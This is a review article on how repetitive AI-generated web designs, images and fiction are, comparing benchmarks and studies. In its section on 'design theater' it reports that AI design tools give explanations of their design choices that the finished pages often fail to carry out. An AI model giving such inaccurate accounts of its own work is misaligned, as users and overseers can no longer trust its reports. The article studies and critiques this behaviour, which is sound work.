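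The human originality score has a different weakness, since it compares human designs only with the models' designs. If every designer had drawn the same page in a style that no model uses, the human score would still be high. The score of 0.764 therefore shows that the designers' work is some way from the models', but it does not measure how much designers differ from one another on the same brief.

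The human creative range is also surprisingly large. A difference of 0.902 leaves a similarity of 0.098. Even if colour contributed nothing, the layout similarity could average no more than 0.11, compared with at least 0.35 for the models. The software must have found almost nothing to match between two human designs for the same kind of screen, although two settings pages, for example, would normally both have a menu and a form.

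The designers may have organised their screens that differently, but the score may also be less accurate on human work. The extra layer learned to recognise structure from pages that four language models had written, and the 100 rehash judgements also concerned generated designs. The score also depends on the page's code, and a page exported from a drawing program can nest its boxes quite differently from one written by a model, even if the two look much the same.

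Kombai sells AI design tools, so it would also benefit if customers believed that general-purpose models produce repetitive pages. The paper declares this interest and describes its method in enough detail for others to check it.

These doubts apply much more to the distance between people and models than to the finding that models resemble one another. But without a reliable figure for human designers, it is hard to know whether 0.592 is unusually low or roughly what any fifteen competent designers would produce.

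### Which pages designers prefer

A model's originality doesn't seem to predict whether designers like its work. For Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026), 68 professional designers cast 4,311 blind votes between designs for 33 real client briefs. The votes produce an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess in which a win raises a player's rating, and raises it more against a strong opponent. Seven models appear in both benchmarks:

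| Model | Originality | Creative range | Criteria met | Elo from designers' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.574 | 99.2% | 1691 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.642 | 0.487 | 98.8% | 1668 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.646 | 0.472 | 99.1% | 1638 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.623 | 0.617 | 97.6% | 1434 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.547 | 0.615 | 96.8% | 1415 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.568 | 0.565 | 97.8% | 1335 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.643 | 0.603 | 97.8% | 1247 |

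Across these seven models, originality and Elo are essentially uncorrelated (rank correlation about −0.07). Claude Opus 5.5 is the designers' favourite of the seven but one of the least original. Grok 4.7 is nearly as original as GPT-6 Astra but won only 23% of its votes. Seven models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and the two benchmarks used different briefs.

Voters compare two answers to one brief, so repetition across briefs has little chance to affect the result. It may still have had some effect, because the designers cast about 63 votes each on average and could have begun to recognise a model's house style. Contra Labs belongs to a marketplace where clients hire designers, so it too has an interest in how people and models compare. A system called Gestalt came first with 90% of its votes, followed by the human entries with 74% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 73%.

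### Ten pages from one brief

Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, measured how much it helps a user who dislikes a page to ask the same model for another. They took 100 briefs, each with the text and pictures for the page, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 make ten pages for each. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different items would be as varied as the set. Ten identical pages score 1, ten pages with nothing in common score 10, and five copies each of two completely different designs score 2.

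When the researchers compared screenshots, GPT-5.5's ten pages scored 2.4 for variety and Kimi K2.6's scored 3.2. A score of 2.4 means that a user who asks GPT-5.5 for a page ten times gets as much variety as two to three different designs would provide.

Shared content is unlikely to fully explain the low scores. Ten people working from the same text and pictures wouldn't score 10 either, because their pages would share that content. But when Triaridis and colleagues stripped the text and pictures out of the code and compared what was left, the scores were even lower, at 2.2 and 2.4. They used a different embedding for that comparison, so the drop may mean little, but removing the content didn't reveal ten different structures.

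### Five tools and three companies' models

Most people design pages with a product built around a model rather than with the bare model. In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) gave 24 tasks to five such products: ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Firebase Studio, Vercel's v0 and Bolt. They compared the resulting 120 interfaces task by task, using UIClip embeddings of whole screenshots for overall appearance. For colour and layout, they used distances much like those Goree and colleagues had used for older websites, based on how much one page would have to change to match the other.

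The researchers call the result a Design Homogeneity Index, but all three parts are distances, so a lower number means that the pages are more alike:

| | Most similar pair of tools | Least similar pair of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Claude and v0, 0.119 | ChatGPT and Firebase Studio, 0.151 |
| Layout | Bolt and Claude, 0.181 | ChatGPT and Claude, 0.211 |
| Colour | Claude and v0, 20.6 | Bolt and ChatGPT, 39.7 |

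The average distance is 0.137 for appearance and 0.196 for layout. Each row has its own scale, so distances can't be compared across rows. The largest distance is 1.3 times the smallest for appearance, 1.2 times for layout and 1.9 times for colour. From this, Imteyaz and colleagues conclude that the tools converge in appearance and layout and vary more in colour.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the narrow ranges alone. The range would also be narrow if five tools made completely different pages for every task and all the pairs were about equally far apart. Judging whether 0.137 is a small distance requires a baseline, such as the distance between pages for unrelated tasks or between human designs. Imteyaz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human reference.

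The appearance measure is also less reliable than the segment score. When Rusia and colleagues tried UIClip on whole pages without their extra layer, it matched their reviewers' choices in 73.8% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the segment score.

Three of the five tools used Anthropic's models. Claude and Bolt both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and v0 ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. ChatGPT used GPT-5 Thinking, and Firebase Studio used Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every row, the most similar pair both used Anthropic models, and the least similar pair used models from different companies. This suggests that switching products without switching the company behind the model brings less variety than might be expected from the number of products on the market. The product still has some effect, because Bolt and Claude shared a model but weren't the most similar pair in appearance or colour.

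The three least similar pairs all include ChatGPT, which fits the high originality of two newer OpenAI models in Design Creativity Bench. The match is loose because the models in the two studies are generations apart and ChatGPT was the only tool in this study with an OpenAI model.

Both groups of researchers restricted the use of outside libraries. Imteyaz and colleagues point out that a shared restriction may have made the pages more alike. It could also have made them more varied, if ready-made components are one reason vibe-coded sites look the same. The pages people ordinarily get from these tools, often built with a library such as Tailwind, could therefore be more or less varied than the ones in these tests.

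### Colour and layout

The two studies broadly agree that different models lay out pages in similar ways. Design Creativity Bench provides much stronger evidence because it has reference points for comparison, including the larger differences between unrelated tasks.

Only Imteyaz and colleagues report colour separately, so the two papers can't really be said to disagree about it. Rusia and colleagues give colour a small weight in a combined score. They chose this weight partly because it fitted their reviewers' judgements, and in the rehash test the reviewers were judging composition.

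More variety in colour between tools is compatible with the complaints about purple and cream, because each tool could still be repeating its own palette. To test this, a researcher would have to measure how much one tool's colours change from task to task. Imteyaz and colleagues compared only pages made for the same task, and Rusia and colleagues combine colour with other features in one overall score, so neither study shows whether a tool that uses cream for a bakery's page would also use it for a bank's.

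### Reasons that don't reach the page

The five tools also generate explanations of their designs as they work. An explanation might mention a three-column grid, tabs that work from the keyboard or a dark mode switch, and justify the choice by the audience's needs. Imteyaz and colleagues call these explanations "design theater" when they have little to do with the finished page.

The researchers collected every statement specific enough to check, leaving out promises such as making a page user-friendly. Two evaluators scored each statement 1 if the page fully carried it out, 0.5 if it did so in part and 0 if it didn't. The average across the tools was 0.75. The researchers summarise this as tools failing to carry out roughly 25% of their stated design reasons, but the 25% is the share of points lost, including half points lost on statements that were partly carried out. A tool that carried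 out half of its statements fully and the other half partly would also score 0.75.

The shortfall was 19% for tasks about styling, 21% for tasks about structure and 34% for tasks about function, such as a restaurant booking that has to work from start to finish. Claude had the best overall score, 0.87, and Firebase Studio the worst, 0.53.

Each task also implied two principles of good interface design without naming them, such as letting a user undo a mistake. The tools applied about half of these principles overall, but on the eight functional tasks, four of the five tools applied at most one principle out of sixteen. This is much worse than the pass rates above 90% in Design Creativity Bench. The models were older, but the tests also differ. Most of the criteria in the mortgage example concern what is visible on the screen, while a principle such as recovery from errors concerns what happens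 when someone uses the interface. Pages can look similarly finished and also share faults that are not visible on the screen.

Imteyaz and colleagues argue that explanations can also disguise repetition. Mentioning the client's audience makes a page seem tailored to it, even if the tool would have used the same layout anyway. Their score doesn't test for this. A tool could put the same three-column grid on every page, explain why it suits each client, and get full marks because the grid is there. Detecting this would require swapping the explanations between the bakery's page and the bank's to see whether they still fit.

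## Do image generators settle on stock pictures?

Image generators often return to the same few ideas when a prompt is open-ended, and some of those ideas are stock ones, such as wedding rings for marriage. The best-known evidence is a study in which hundreds of runs drifted towards scenes such as lighthouses, cathedrals and grand rooms. That study joined two models in a loop, which few people do, so tests that give a model the same prompt several times are a better guide to ordinary use.

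### From a prime minister to a red room

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) built a loop from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an image generator, and LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. SDXL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became SDXL's next prompt. Each run lasted 100 rounds without human involvement.

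One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents while trying to sell the public a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed what might be a politician in front of a newspaper. Later pictures showed one or more people reading in a library. The library grew grander until it became a luxurious room, which was red by the end.

The researchers wanted starting points as different from one another as possible, so they had a language model write 100 one-sentence scenes. Then, in 2,000 attempts, their software replaced the least unusual scene in the set whenever a new one was more unusual. They ran each prompt at seven temperature settings for LLaVA, from 0.1 to 1.3, so the study's 700 runs come from only 100 starting prompts.

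Hintze and colleagues compared the embedding of each description with that of the one before to see when the runs settled. The changes levelled off after about 20 rounds but didn't stop. The typical distance between consecutive descriptions (1 minus their cosine similarity) stayed at about 0.13 at low temperatures and 0.22 at high ones, which add more randomness. The high-temperature runs still ended among the same kinds of scene.

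Hintze and colleagues identified those scenes with k-means clustering, which sorts embeddings into a chosen number of groups so that each embedding is close to the centre of its group. They tried different numbers of groups and found that, for the 700 final descriptions together, using more than 12 brought little improvement. The groups, which they call "visual elevator music", include lighthouses by the sea, cities at night, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and village scenes.

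The number 12 is less certain than it seems, because k-means divides any data into groups, even if no natural groups exist. For single temperatures, the same method gave between 14 and 20 groups. Hintze and colleagues interpret the lower pooled number as a sign that runs at different temperatures ended in the same places. That could explain why the number didn't rise when they pooled the runs, but not why it fell, since groups that are distinct at one temperature should still be there in the pooled data. Some groups are also broad, such as one for sports and action and another for natural landscapes and animals, so two pictures in the same group can look quite different.

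Most of the groups are kinds of subject, and they come from the loop rather than from ordinary prompts. But PetaPixel's headline, *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025), turned the finding into a general claim about styles.

Hintze and colleagues repeated the experiment with every combination of four image generators and four describing models, with 40 runs for each. The runs again ended in clusters of similar pictures, with slight differences between combinations. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from round to round, and the choice of image generator for only 0.2%. This measure favoured the influence of the describing model because it tracked changes in the descriptions, which that model wrote. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute the similarity to the image generator alone. The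 instruction to LLaVA may also have contributed, since it asked for "vivid, artistic terms", which might well lead a model to describe an ordinary coast as stormy.

A few runs lasted 1,000 rounds. The picture from round 100 generally kept coming back, but according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, a run sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif several hundred rounds later. Hintze and colleagues didn't analyse these long runs systematically.

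### Why a loop exaggerates

Some drift is unavoidable in such a loop. Fifty words can't record everything in a picture, so the prime minister's papers can disappear once a description omits them. The generator also has to add details that the description doesn't specify. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) gives the example of a loop that starts from "a happy day". The first picture must contain particular people, places or objects, the next description mentions some of them, and the next picture adds more.

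Loss of detail explains why a run leaves its subject, but unrelated runs will end up with similar pictures only if some pictures are easier to reach than to leave. Suppose only two pictures are possible, a politician and a library. In each round, a politician has a 10% chance of becoming a library, and a library has a 1% chance of becoming a politician. If every run starts with a politician, 82% show a library after 20 rounds, and the share levels off at 10/11, or 91%. It would level off at the same figure if every run started with a library, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. The 1% chance of leaving also means that a run occasionally switches after a long stay, much like the switches in the 1,000-round runs.

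A loop can therefore reveal a preference too weak to notice in a single picture, but it also makes the preference look much stronger than it is for someone who makes only one picture. Hintze told Scimex that he attributes the preference largely to the training pictures, which reflect what people like to photograph. The study didn't change the training data to test this.

People also alter material when they pass it along a chain. Hintze and colleagues cite experiments that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published in 1932. People reproduced stories and pictures from memory and gradually made them fit their own expectations. In a later experiment, each person learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. The answers tended towards a rising straight line, whatever relationship the first person had seen.

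Hintze and colleagues suggest that variety collapses more completely in AI loops than in human ones, but they ran no human chains. *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* (2024) describes a fairer design, in which people and GPT-4 followed the same instructions in chains of ten rounds. The pictures were grids of 49 red or white tiles, so the experiment can't show whether chains drift towards stock images such as lighthouses. A version with photographs could test whether people would keep the prime minister in the picture for longer than LLaVA did.

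SDXL and LLaVA both date from 2023, so the loop also provides little evidence about the image generators people use in 2026. It is weak support for broad claims about culture, such as Ahmed Elgammal's argument about cultural stagnation in Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026).

### Ten pictures from one caption

Triaridis and colleagues, who measured how much ten web pages from one brief differed, ran a similar test on newer image generators. Each generator made ten pictures for each of 50 captions of ordinary photographs, such as "A cat is curled up next to a light teddy bear". On the Vendi score, which again runs from 1 (no variety) to 10, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 2.2, FLUX.2-flex 3.3 and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 3.8. A second embedding gave somewhat different scores but the same order. Two of the three researchers work for Microsoft, so they have an interest in how its model compares.

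Part of the similarity comes from the captions, since all ten pictures of the cat must contain a cat and a teddy bear. Real photographs with the same caption would provide a reference point. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) makes that comparison for older generators. The photographs were more varied than the generated pictures, and the gap became clearer as the researchers examined more pictures. Among the generators tested with captions, SDXL came closest to the variety of the photographs, so it wasn't unusually repetitive for its generation.

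The Vendi score is only a rough guide to how varied people find a set of pictures. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) compared the score with people's judgements of which of two sets was more varied. With a suitable embedding, the score matched those judgements about 65% of the time, and about 80% when the two sets came from more clearly different models.

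People also need a precise question to judge variety. In a pilot test with sets of eight pictures, raters gave the expected answer only 27% of the time when asked just which set was more varied. When the question named an attribute, such as the material of a chair, and raters first counted the different kinds they saw, the figure rose to 78%. Without that help, one rater might call a set varied because it shows different objects, while another might call it uniform because the objects are all made of wood.

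Abstract subjects give a model more freedom than a cat with a teddy bear. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *ACVA-Bench*, gave six image generators 150 Chinese words for abstract concepts, such as freedom and loyalty, and asked for three pictures of each. The prompt named the concept and ruled out text in the picture but suggested no objects or scene. A language model then judged whether each picture expressed the concept:

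| Model | Pictures that expressed the concept | Average distance between pictures of one concept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 90.4% | 0.173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 79.6% | 0.246 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 53.6% | 0.228 |
| GLM-Image | 48.7% | 0.274 |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 0.297 |
| NextStep-1.1 | 10.2% | 0.286 |

GPT-Image-2 expressed the concepts best and varied its pictures least. It repeatedly drew wedding rings and hearts for marriage and a bird in flight for freedom. These stock images score well because nearly everyone understands them. Much of the variety from models at the bottom of the table is of little use, because most of their pictures don't express the concept at all.

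Wang and colleagues also had a model describe the central metaphor of each picture, to distinguish new ideas from old ones in a new style. For example, a user who asks for another picture of freedom may get the same bird in watercolour. In 31% of NextStep-1.1's sets, the pictures looked different but had similar metaphors.

The study includes no pictures made by people, who might also draw rings if they had to express marriage in one picture without words. The automatic judge's scores also correlated at only 0.36 with human ratings on 90 pictures. This weak agreement matters more for the small differences in the middle of the table than for the large gap between GPT-Image-2 and NextStep-1.1.

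### Do newer models vary less?

*Quantifying Stylistic Convergence in Stable Diffusion Models*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, compares Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL and 3.5. The early versions had only a weak default style, but the newer ones had a stronger one, especially when the prompt gave little guidance. The trend wasn't steady, since XL had a particularly strong default style and 3.5 sometimes had a weaker one.

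Albuquerque and colleagues, by contrast, found that newer models did better. Across 24,591 judgements of five models, raters scored the newer Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 as better than or equal to every other model, while the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 beat none of the others. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and Google made three of the five models, but a comparison between Google's own older and newer models is less open to suspicion than a win over a competitor would be.

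Both results can be true. Albuquerque and colleagues asked about the attributes of objects, such as the colour of an apple, while the thesis measures visual style. A generator could draw red, green and yellow apples that all have the same soft light and blurred background. That would be enough variety for a shopkeeper who needs pictures of different apples, but not for a magazine that wants each article to have its own look.

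The thesis also contains evidence against a simple decline in variety. Pictures that people made and shared using SDXL-based models were more varied in style than those made with models based on version 1.5, although SDXL had the stronger default style. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion and train it further on pictures they choose, and users share many of these variants online. The variants may have increased the variety, but SDXL users may also have written more varied prompts, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

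Disley (2026), in *Spot the Pipeline*, gives a reason to doubt that variants are the main source of stock pictures. He showed 15 experienced users 25 pictures made from plain prompts, such as "a small robot on a desk", and asked which of five tools had made each one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The users recognised FLUX.1-schnell 48% of the time and Z-Image Turbo 45%, but SDXL only 24% and two community-made models from the Stable Diffusion family 23% and 12%. They mistook one of those two for the other more often than they identified it correctly.

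The participants saw no labelled examples beforehand, so some may have noticed that two pictures had different styles without being able to name the tools. The test was also small, with only one picture for each combination of tool and prompt. But the result fits the thesis if the variants' defaults look alike and the variety in shared pictures comes mostly from detailed prompts.

Prompts can also make generated images look alike. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2024), in *Patterns of Creativity*, point out that guides for early versions of Stable Diffusion recommended phrases such as "cinematic" and "highly detailed", and that users came to rely on templates. In a collection of 1.8 million prompts from October 2022, about 11,000 short phrases each appeared at least 300 times. If thousands of people ask for a cinematic picture, their pictures will look alike partly because of that shared request.

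### How guidance narrows the choice

A diffusion model that uses guidance predicts the noise in the unfinished picture twice at each step, once with the prompt (*c*) and once without it (*u*). The software then combines the predictions as

*u* + *w* × (*c* − *u*),

where *w* is the guidance strength. At a strength of 1, the result is simply the prediction with the prompt. At 7.5, the default for SDXL that Hintze and colleagues used, the software exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes by a factor of 7.5.

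Guidance favours pictures that fit the prompt unmistakably. For example, the training data might contain equal numbers of two kinds of lighthouse picture, a tower alone on a cliff and a small tower seen through a kitchen window. People might caption the first kind "a lighthouse" 90% of the time and the second kind 60% of the time. Without extra guidance, a perfect model given that caption would draw the cliff in 60% of cases. In an idealised version of guidance, the odds of drawing the cliff are the ratio of the two captioning rates, 1.5, raised to the power *w*, the guidance strength. At a strength of 7.5, the odds are 1.5<sup>7.5</sup> to 1, or about 21 to 1, so the cliff appears in 95% of pictures. Real generators follow this rule only approximately, but the example shows how guidance can produce stock pictures even if the training data are balanced.

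Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, measured the trade-off on an image generator from Meta. Their first score reflects how evenly the model chose among attributes that the prompt left open, such as the material of a table. The second reflects how reliably it drew an attribute that the prompt specified:

| Guidance strength | Variety when the prompt leaves the choice open | Success with a specified attribute |
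|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.261 |
| 5.0 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| 7.5 | 0.802 | 0.315 |

Most of the change came between guidance values of 2.0 and 5.0. In this test, raising guidance further reduced variety and improved accuracy only slightly.

Teotia and colleagues found a similar pattern with size across four models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.815 for variety, and the largest, FLUX.1-dev with 12 billion, scored 0.785. The models also differed in design and training data, so size may not explain this small difference. By default, all four drew mostly passenger aircraft and wooden tables, though some could draw a military aircraft or a glass table on request.

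Changing the starting noise doesn't always make the images more varied. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) reports that runs from different starting noise can lock into similar paths in the first steps, when the overall layout takes shape. If the prompt asks for a cat and a teddy bear, later steps can still change the cat's fur, but by then the cat may already be on the left and the teddy bear on the right.

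### Training on people's taste

Developers tune image generators on human preferences, as they do language models. They train a reward model to predict which of two pictures people will choose, then adjust the generator so that its pictures receive higher scores. If the reward model gives its highest score to a smooth, sunlit face, drawing a different one will not raise the generator's score. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) reports that ordinary training of this kind can make a model repeat facial features, poses and even the colour of lettering.

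Reward models can also make different subjects look more alike. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) adjusted individual pictures to raise their scores from two common reward models. Afterwards, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures of Black people as showing white people. A generator trained on the same scores might change less, because the study optimised the pictures directly.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether users can get an unattractive picture when they want one. They took 300 ordinary captions and added qualities that a rating guide treats as bad, such as poor lighting or a lack of detail. A language model judged whether the picture made from the altered caption matched that caption better than a picture made from the original one. For DanceFlux, a version of the Flux generator tuned on a reward model's scores, the altered caption's picture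 was no better a match about 64% of the time. DanceFlux also drew happy faces more reliably than Flux Dev, the model it came from, but was much worse at angry ones.

This mainly tests whether a generator follows its prompt, but it also matters for variety. If a generator adds the same flattering light to a wedding and a funeral, the two pictures look more alike, even though the requests have little in common. Some critics call this polished look "platform realism".

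Reward models often caused the problem. Guo and colleagues tested several of them on which of two pictures better matched a request for an unconventional look. HPSv3, a recent reward model, chose correctly in only 38% of cases. CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with text and was not trained on people's preferences, chose correctly in 91%. HPSv3 also scored about 10,000 real paintings lower, on average, than pictures from most modern image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.2, while polished AI pictures often get between 10 and 15.

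One reason may be that HPSv3's developers trained it only on pairs of pictures on which raters agreed strongly. This removes careless answers, but it also removes pictures that some people love and others dislike, so the model learns mostly from shared tastes. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) describes a similar effect. When researchers repeatedly rewrote prompts to raise the pictures' scores from reward models based on consensus, the pictures drifted towards an oversaturated "AI look". A reward model that accounted for the individual user led to more realistic pictures.

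Tuning doesn't always produce this polish. Flux Krea's developers tuned it to their own taste, partly to avoid the AI look, and it followed the unusual requests better than any other Flux model that Guo and colleagues tested. Google's Nano Banana did better still. A model tuned to one team's taste can still give all its users the same style, even if that style is less familiar.

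## Does AI fiction repeat the same plots, names and genre conventions?

Lighthouses, one of the scenes that the picture loops drifted towards, are also a common setting in AI fiction. When a prompt specifies no details, current models reuse a small set of names, jobs and places. When a prompt gives them a situation to develop, they also repeat plot turns. People given the same prompts write more varied stories, but how much more varied depends on who the writers are. There is much less evidence on genre fiction, where human writers also follow conventions.

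### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small models that were current in April 2026: GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, OLMo 7B Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They gave each model five variants of the prompt "Write a story", 1,000 times each. At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and "keeper" in 48.1%. The name Elias appeared in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

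The models share this stock but differ in which parts they use most. Elias appears mainly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in OLMo's. Claude rarely uses any of the three names but mentions lighthouses more often than the other models do.

Human writers rarely use these words. Hamilton and Mimno checked 272,600 amateur stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories based on ideas that others post. Elias appears in 50 of them and a lighthouse in 235, each less than 0.1%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those writers were responding to many different ideas. A thousand people told only to write a story would probably repeat some themes too, but it is hard to believe that half of them would choose a lighthouse.

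Counting only the names that models are already known to overuse can miss new ones. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) therefore calculate the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a first name. If *c*<sub>i</sub> of the *N* characters have name *i*, the chance is the sum of *c*<sub>i</sub>(*c*<sub>i</sub> − 1) over all names, divided by *N*(*N* − 1). For example, if four of ten characters are called Elias and the other six all have different names, the chance is (4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or about 13%.

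Across 20 models writing in four languages, the average repetition rate was 7.3%, about the same as picking each name at random from 14 equally likely names. When the researchers banned the known favourites, other names took their place, so counting only the name Elias would have overstated the improvement.

### What the policeman does next

In Franz Kafka's short story "Give It Up!", a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the beginning of the story and had it write 100 continuations. None resembled Kafka's. GPT-4's choices were reasonable individually, but they recurred across the continuations. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark.

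Xu and colleagues devised a score called Sui Generis, Latin for "of its own kind", to measure this kind of repetition. They divide a story into segments of 30 or 50 words. To score a segment, they cut the story off at each earlier point and have a model write 20 new continuations from there. GPT-4 then judges whether each continuation contains a similar plot event, ignoring details such as names. The score for that cut is −ln *p*, where *p* is the share of continuations that contain a similar event and ln is the natural logarithm. An event that appears in 10 of the 20 continuations scores 0.69, and one that appears in only one scores 3.00.

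The segment's final score is a weighted average over all cuts. Each cut counts 10% less than the one before it, because an event is especially predictable if the model generates it from the opening alone.

An event that never appears would have an infinite score, since *p* would be 0. The most unusual segments in the worked example score 13.82, which suggests that the researchers replace 0 with one in a million. Going from one echo to none then raises the score far more than going from ten echoes to one. A story's average therefore depends mostly on how many of its segments have no echoes.

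The researchers scored 50 stories from r/WritingPrompts and 50 Wikipedia summaries of television episodes, along with stories that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same prompts. The human stories scored much higher. Llama 3's stories scored only slightly higher when GPT-4, rather than Llama 3, wrote the alternative continuations, so the two models produced many of the same plot turns. Four people also rated how surprising they found 159 segments, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the scores.

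But the score compares each story with what a model would have written. If ten people had all given Kafka's policeman the same strange reply, all ten stories would still score well if the models didn't produce it. The study shows that people's plots are hard for these models to predict, but not that they differ from one another. It also used models from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 and Llama 3.

### Time as a river

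Jiang and colleagues' test of open-ended requests covers shorter pieces, such as metaphors, mottos and product descriptions. They chose their 100 requests from 26,070 that people had put to GPT-4 in real conversations, 58% of which asked for creative content. They tested more than 70 models, the newest from early 2025, and measured similarity between models as well as repetition within each one. The average cosine similarity between two models' answers to the same request was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, both described a phone case as "sleek, without compromising". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

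Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarities are less impressive than they look. The original study compared them with pairs of answers to different requests, which rarely share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs were above 0.8, so a similarity of 0.8 doesn't establish that two answers contain the same idea. Some repetition remains even by this comparison, since the original study's pairs of answers to the same request were above 0.8 two to three times as often.

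Schaeffer and colleagues also found the river metaphor to be common. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. The figure was 90.2% in answers from 43 of the models in the original study. Weaving, which had looked like a second cluster, appeared in only 3.3%.

Metaphors for time were among the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Models that make the same comparison may be accurately reflecting human habit. To find out, the researchers began collecting metaphors from paid participants online, but they left these submissions out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

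*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares models' answers on 25 measures of content and form. It reports that between 2024 and 2026 each model's own answers became more alike, but answers from different models did not. It also reports that embeddings of whole answers capture form very poorly, although people take form into account when they judge similarity. Studies that rely on such embeddings may therefore miss differences that a reader would notice.

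### People and models with the same prompt

The fairest way to judge AI fiction is to give people and models the same prompt and see which group's stories vary more. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) made this kind of comparison with creativity tests instead of stories, because shared habits of phrasing could make models' stories look alike even when the ideas differed. They gave three tests to 102 people and 22 models from 2024, and based their main results on seven models from different companies. The first test asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork, the second for a chain of words in which each follows from the one before, and the third for ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

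| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as the people's, but as a set they were much less varied. The form of the answers explains part of the gap. When the researchers kept only one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people.

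Studies of single texts disagree on whether models lag behind people. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) mentions two from 2025 that used similar measures, based on how many short word sequences in a text are new. Professional authors scored 66.2% higher than the models in one study, while models with post-training scored above the average person in the other. Neither result establishes how much a set of stories varies, as Wenger and Kenett's table shows.

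Thennal D K and Hatzel took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, each with two popular human stories of 200 to 300 words. The two stories had appeared within 15 minutes of each other, so the second author had little time to borrow from the first. Ten models then wrote two stories for each prompt. In each comparison, a judge received a reference story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative.

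For most of the judging, GPT-5 reduced each story to its themes, actions and outcomes, and an embedding model compared the results. This method agreed with human judges 82% of the time. When the reference story was by a person, another person's story was judged closer to it than a model's in only 30.8% of cases. When the reference was by a model, the same model's other story was usually judged closer. The rate was 80% to 90% for most of the larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and 73.9% for Kimi K2.5.

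A person's story is usually closer to a model's than to another person's. This would happen if stories were points, with people's spread evenly around a circle and models' bunched at its centre. A point on the circle would be closer to the centre than to another random point on the circle two times out of three. Thennal D K and Hatzel similarly think the leading models write a kind of average story, which is fairly close to what any one person might write but lacks the variation found among people's stories.

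Human judges supported this, though on few comparisons. When the reference was a person's story, they chose the model's story 72.7% of the time, but there were only 11 such comparisons. When the reference was a model's story, they chose a different model's story over a person's in 91.1% of their judgements on 28 comparisons. One model repeating itself can't explain this second result. However, the stories were all very short, and a longer story gives a writer more chances to depart from the average.

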